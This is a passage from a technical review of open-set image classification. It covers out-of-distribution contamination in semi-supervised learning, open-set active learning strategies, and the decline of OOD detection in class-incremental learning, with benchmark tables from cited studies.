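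|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| FlexMatch | 79.2 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| SoftMatch | 72.7 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| DS3L | 72.5 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 66.8 |

The sixth source, a set of surface textures, has only 5,640 images, enough for 10% contamination. It did no measurable harm.

CIFAR-100 images, which are near OOD, lowered every method's accuracy the most. Random variation between seeds doesn't explain this. FixMatch's accuracy without contamination had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the five seeds, but its 8.8-point drop is about four times the standard error of the difference. FlexMatch's 14.9-point drop is about ten times the standard error. FixMatch's 0.8-point drop with house numbers could easily be due to random variation.

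### Whether wrong pseudo-labels caused the damage

The obvious explanation is that unfamiliar images passed the confidence filter and taught the classifier wrong labels. Chen and colleagues tested this by dividing the share of unfamiliar images that passed by the share of familiar images that passed. If a share r of the pool is unfamiliar and this ratio is ρ, unfamiliar images make up

rρ / (1 − r + rρ)

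of the accepted pseudo-labels. For FixMatch with half the pool from CIFAR-100, they report a ratio of 2.2% over the last ten epochs, so only about 2% of the accepted labels belonged to unfamiliar images. The classifier mislabels 29% of familiar test images even without contamination, so familiar images probably contributed many more wrong labels than that.

The sources that leaked most also did the least harm. These are FixMatch's results when 10% of the pool was unfamiliar, compared with an accuracy of 71.3% without contamination:

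| Source | Pass rate relative to familiar images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 71.0% |
| STL-10 | 2.3% | 71.1% |
| Textures | 3.7% | 74.7% |
| Noise | 4.0% | 75.6% |
| House numbers | 4.2% | 74.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5% | 75.9% |

The increases in accuracy may be due to chance, since they are at most about one and a half standard errors. But the amount of leakage clearly doesn't predict the damage, and the kind of data that leaks may matter more. A fox labelled "dog" can change the features the classifier uses to recognize dogs, whereas an image of noise labelled "dog" looks so unlike a dog that the classifier can learn it as a separate case.

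Leakage may also have been worse earlier in training. The reported accuracy is each run's best at any point, while the leakage is an average over the end of the run, so the two may describe different stages. However, *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* suggests that leakage grows with time. It tracked pseudo-labels on photographs of plants and animals, with ten labelled images per class, where the model could also assign an unknown species to a broader group. Most correct labels appeared early, and a later wave of labels put unknown species into groups that were too specific. The proposed remedy, age-gating, stops assigning new labels to a group once the first wave has passed.

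Another possible cause is that the contaminated runs trained on fewer familiar images per batch. Every batch had 448 unlabelled images, but when half the pool was unfamiliar, only about 224 of them were familiar. Each familiar image therefore appeared about 230 times over the whole run instead of 460. The standard FixMatch loss also divides by the full batch size, which halves the weight of the familiar pseudo-labels if the filter rejects all the unfamiliar images.

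The house numbers, digits and noise diluted the batches as much as the CIFAR-100 images did, so their effect gives a rough idea of how much dilution matters. They lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.5 points, compared with 8.8 points for CIFAR-100. They lowered FlexMatch's by 8.2 to 9.8 points, compared with 14.9, so more than half of FlexMatch's loss with CIFAR-100 may have little to do with how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes. A cleaner test would remove the unfamiliar images from each batch without replacing them, which would keep the dilution but eliminate the wrong labels.

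The results for STL-10 are also hard to explain by unknown classes alone. Nine of its ten labelled classes are also in CIFAR-10, so many of its images probably show known objects. Yet it harmed FixMatch almost as much as CIFAR-100 did, and reportedly hardly any of its images passed the filter.

The leakage figures themselves may be wrong. SoftMatch gives every image some weight, so if any positive weight counts as passing, its ratio should be about 100%. Chen and colleagues report 3.1% or 3.2% for all six sources, from animals to pure noise. Such a constant value could be 100% multiplied by a fixed factor of about 1/32, for instance because the software averaged in training steps for which it recorded nothing. If the same factor affected FixMatch, CIFAR-100 images passed at about 70% of the rate for images from familiar classes and made up about two fifths of the accepted labels. Wrong labels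 would then be a much more plausible cause of the damage. The sources would still rank in the same order, because the factor would apply to all of them.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that contamination can go unnoticed when accuracy stays stable. They measure how unevenly the model spreads its predictions over the classes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average prediction and a uniform one. When house numbers made up half the pool, this divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for FixMatch, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When CIFAR-100 was the known dataset, with 400 labels, the divergence rose from 0.16 to 1.43 and accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2%.

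But the index includes the predictions for the house numbers. If a ten-class model put all of them in one class and spread the familiar images evenly across all ten, the index would be 0.63 even if the model classified every familiar image correctly. A high value shows that the model puts the unfamiliar images in a few classes, which is a useful warning about the pool, but it doesn't show that the classifier has deteriorated.

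### Spending the labelling budget on unknown classes

Active learning also starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, but a person provides the new labels. In each round, the system chooses a batch of examples, called queries, for the person to label, and then retrains. The traditional strategy, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples whose predicted classes are least certain, such as those with the highest softmax entropy. These examples often lie near the boundary between two classes, where a label is most informative.

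A fox may also get an uncertain prediction from a classifier of dogs and cats. Uncertainty sampling chooses queries by their entropy, the same number that a detector uses as an OOD score. The better entropy is at detecting foxes, the more foxes uncertainty sampling will send to the person, who can only reply that they are neither dogs nor cats. If the classifier is instead certain that a fox is a dog, uncertainty sampling does not select the fox, and nobody corrects the error.

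Query precision is the share of queried examples that belong to known classes. At a precision of 20%, a useful label takes five queries on average, and at 60% it takes fewer than two.

Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, compared strategies over ten rounds of 1,500 queries. For CIFAR-100, they treated 20, 30 or 40 of the 100 classes as known and started with 40 labelled images per known class. The pool contained the rest of the training images, including all those of the unknown classes. This is the accuracy on the known classes after the last round, in percent:

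| Strategy | 20 known classes | 30 known | 40 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| Least certain first | 62.3 | 53.5 | 50.8 |
| Most certain first | 65.3 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| EAOA (best earlier method) | 74.6 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| E²OAL, without training on labelled unknowns | 75.9 | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| E²OAL | 82.2 | 72.1 | 68.0 |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection here and in eight of the nine settings that Zong and colleagues tested on three datasets. In *SAMOSA*, Kim, Khanna and Agiollo (2025) found the same for entropy in eight of nine settings. In both studies the exception was CIFAR-10 with two known classes, where every strategy exceeded 94%.

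Choosing the examples that the classifier is most certain about barely beats random selection, because the classifier has little to learn from images it already recognizes. The better methods therefore first discard examples that probably belong to unknown classes and then choose informative ones from the rest. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, tested how much the first step contributes on CIFAR-100 with 20 known classes. Their method did worse than random selection without this step, but much better than random when they kept it and chose by entropy from the remaining examples. They found the same pattern with three-dimensional models of objects.

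### Query precision from round to round

E²OAL, the method of Zong and colleagues, has a target precision of 60% and corrects its filter after each round according to the precision it achieved. Its precision stayed close to the target from the early rounds on. EAOA also has a target, but its precision started lower and fluctuated because the method can adjust its filter only in small fixed steps.

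The supply of known images limits the precision that any method can maintain. With 20 known classes, the CIFAR-100 pool has only 9,200 known images, so precision over 15,000 queries cannot exceed 61%. In one test, Zong and colleagues chose images only by how likely they were to be known. They found 7,934 known images, which is a precision of 53% but also 86% of the known images in the pool. Random selection would have found about 2,800. A fall in precision in later rounds may therefore mean that the method has already found most of the known images.

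High precision also does not always give the best accuracy. SAMOSA trains two networks on the same labels, one with ordinary training and the other with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Both networks have an extra class for unknowns. SAMOSA discards images that either network assigns to that class and, from the rest, queries those on which the networks' probabilities differ most. These tend to be unusual examples of a class, such as a kayak in the class "ship".

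SAMOSA starts with lower precision than methods that aim for it directly, but its precision rises quickly in later rounds. Kim and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 images into ten groups by how much the networks disagreed on them, and ran the method on one group at a time. Groups with more disagreement gave lower precision but higher final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 40 known classes, the full method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

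These accuracies are not comparable with those of Zong and colleagues. With 20 known CIFAR-100 classes, random selection scored 74.4% in one study and 64.5% in the other, which is a larger gap than the gaps between most of the strategies.

### When labelled unknowns are useful

A query that returns an example from an unknown class can still be useful. If the annotator has already looked at a hundred foxes, the system can train on them as an extra class, which forces it to learn features that separate foxes from dogs.

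Zong and colleagues first gave the network the true classes of the labelled unknowns, and accuracy on the known classes improved consistently. In practice, the person only marks these images as "unknown", so E²OAL guesses their classes:

1. Compute the features of all labelled images with CLIP, without changing CLIP.
2. Divide the features into clusters, and match clusters to the known classes and to "unknown".
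3. Repeat with different numbers of clusters, and keep the number that best reproduces the labels the person gave.
4. Treat each cluster of unknown images as an extra class in a second output layer, and train both layers together.

This raised accuracy from 75.9% to 82.2% with 20 known CIFAR-100 classes, and from 67.5% to 72.1% with 30. CLIP had probably seen many of the "unknown" classes during pretraining, but features from MoCo, a model trained on images without labels, gave almost the same accuracy with 30 known classes.

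Clustering accounts for only part of the gain. With 30 known classes, putting all the unknowns into one extra class gave 70.7%, so about 70% of the improvement came from using the unknowns at all. A single extra class was less reliable, though, and in some preliminary tests it did worse than ignoring the unknowns.

The target precision also made little difference once the system could learn from unknowns. When Zong and colleagues varied the target between 40% and 70%, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied by less than 1.5 points for each number of known classes. Someone who pays for labels might therefore do better to keep the unknown examples than to try hard to avoid them. But E²OAL had thousands of labelled unknowns by the end, and these experiments don't show how much a few dozen would help.

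### Adding new classes over time

Class-incremental learning adds classes in successive tasks, as in the adapter system described earlier. The classifier has little or no access to the data of earlier tasks, and it must choose among all the classes learned so far. An open-world system should also detect when a new class appears, obtain labels for it and add it to the known classes.

A miss in such a system can last indefinitely. If the detector accepts foxes as dogs instead of flagging them, the system never learns the class "fox". After a false alarm, a system that groups flagged inputs by itself might turn dogs in raincoats into a new class. A person who labels the flagged inputs would correct the false alarm by answering "dog", but could not correct the miss, because they would never see the accepted foxes.

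Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, note that any detection error carries over into the learning that follows. Their main result is that detection is part of class-incremental learning even when no new class appears. The probability that an input x belongs to class j of task k is

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) · P(task k | x)

Suppose a model assigns a picture of a dog a 50% probability of belonging to the pets task and, if it does belong to that task, a 90% probability of being a dog. The overall probability of "dog" is then 45%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so multiplying the two probabilities adds their losses. In this example, most of the total loss of 0.80 comes from identifying the task (0.69), and the rest comes from identifying the dog within it (0.11).

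Identifying the task is closely related to OOD detection. Suppose each task has a detector that treats its own classes as familiar and those of all other tasks as unfamiliar. If every detector gives the right answer a probability of at least q, dividing each task's score by the sum of the scores gives the correct one of T tasks a probability of at least

q / [1 + (T − 1)(1 − q)]

With ten tasks, detectors at 99% guarantee a probability of about 91%, while detectors at 90% guarantee only 47%. With a hundred tasks, detectors at 99% guarantee only 50%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every other detector gives as high a score as the condition allows, but they show how small detection errors can add up as a system learns more tasks.

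Conversely, if a class-incremental classifier has a low loss, its outputs can serve as a detector for each task with a loss at least as low. Good class-incremental learning therefore requires good detection between tasks, and such detection is sufficient when combined with good classification within each task.

A good class-incremental classifier may still fail to detect foxes, because the theorem only requires its detectors to reject classes from other learned tasks, such as trucks. Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to new classes by adding an answer for "none of the tasks", but the extended theorem's conditions require the detectors to reject those classes too. The theorem also describes a model that is already trained, so it doesn't give the number of examples needed to train one.

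### A few saved examples as outliers

Kim and colleagues used the theory to design new methods. One combined HAT, which protects the weights that earlier tasks depend on, with CSI, a strong OOD detection method. When the system had to identify which task each image belonged to, average accuracy over five series of tasks rose from 39.5% to 59.7%. As the theory predicts, the gain was much smaller when the system was told the task, with accuracy rising from 78.1% to 85.2%.

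Another method, MORE, saves a small number of images from earlier tasks and uses them as unfamiliar examples when it trains the detector for a new task. Most methods with such a memory instead keep training on the saved images as examples of their original classes. In some series of tasks, MORE also updates the earlier detectors afterwards with images from later tasks. By the end of a series, the memory holds 10 or 20 images per class, depending on the dataset.

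Halving the memory lowered MORE's average accuracy from 71.6% to 71.4%. The accuracy of DER++, the best of the other memory-based methods, fell from 66.9% to 62.2%. A handful of saved images per class may be too few to represent the class but enough to help a detector reject images from it. All the training images for the current task were still available, so the result doesn't show that a detector can work with only a handful of examples from familiar classes.

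Kim and colleagues also tested whether the system could detect classes from later tasks, which it had not yet learned. MORE had an average AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 78.1% for DER++. MUC, a third method, reached 81.0% although its accuracy was only 58.8%, so accuracy again did not predict detection well. Kim and colleagues had removed 389 similar classes from the ImageNet data used to pretrain the network, so it had not learned these classes under other labels.

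### Detection gets worse as the system learns

Adding classes one task at a time can worsen out-of-distribution detection even when the classifier stays accurate on the old classes. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, using iCaRL, a method that replays saved examples. It measured how well the energy score separated images of the first two classes from images that belonged to none of the ten. Accuracy on the first two classes stayed high throughout, but AUROC fell by 35 points between the first task and the last.

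Across continual-learning methods, how much the features changed correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (0.88) but only weakly with the loss of detection (0.37, which could be due to chance). ElAraby and colleagues identify two other causes.

The first affects scores based on logits. Training on a new task raises the logits of its classes relative to those of older classes. Replaying old examples preserves which old class has the highest logit, but not how high that logit is. In the iCaRL experiment, the energy score with its sign reversed, which should be high for familiar images, fell from about 18 to about 6 for the first task's images. Unfamiliar images scored between 6 and 8. A threshold set after the first task would therefore flag many of that task's images as unfamiliar.

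In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in a system that keeps a pretrained network unchanged and learns a small set of extra inputs for each task. After four tasks on ImageNet-R, the system flagged images of older classes as unfamiliar much more often than images of recent ones. These false alarms would lead an open-world system to treat classes it already knows as new.

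The second cause affects distance-based scores. New classes take up previously empty parts of the feature space, so unfamiliar inputs are closer to some known class. Over the five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance from an unfamiliar image to its nearest familiar neighbour fell by about 28%, although the features of the old classes had hardly moved.

Adding known classes doesn't always make detection harder. In the few-shot tests described earlier, PEELER's AUROC rose when the number of known classes went from five to ten. But in those tests the network had support images for all the classes at once, so no class was older than another.

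The first problem can be partly fixed without retraining. TOOD, the method of ElAraby and colleagues, computes a separate energy score from each task's logits and adjusts it using saved examples from that task. The adjustment has to differ between tasks, because rescaling all the scores in the same way would leave their order unchanged. TOOD raised average AUROC by 3.5 points for iCaRL on CIFAR-10 and by up to 7.4 points on CIFAR-100. Udayangani and colleagues change the classifier so that it responds to a narrower range of features for older classes than for recent ones, which also reduced the false alarms on older classes.

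Neither adjustment frees the space that new classes now occupy. When ElAraby and colleagues applied the same task-by-task correction to distances instead of logits, average AUROC fell by 0.8 points.
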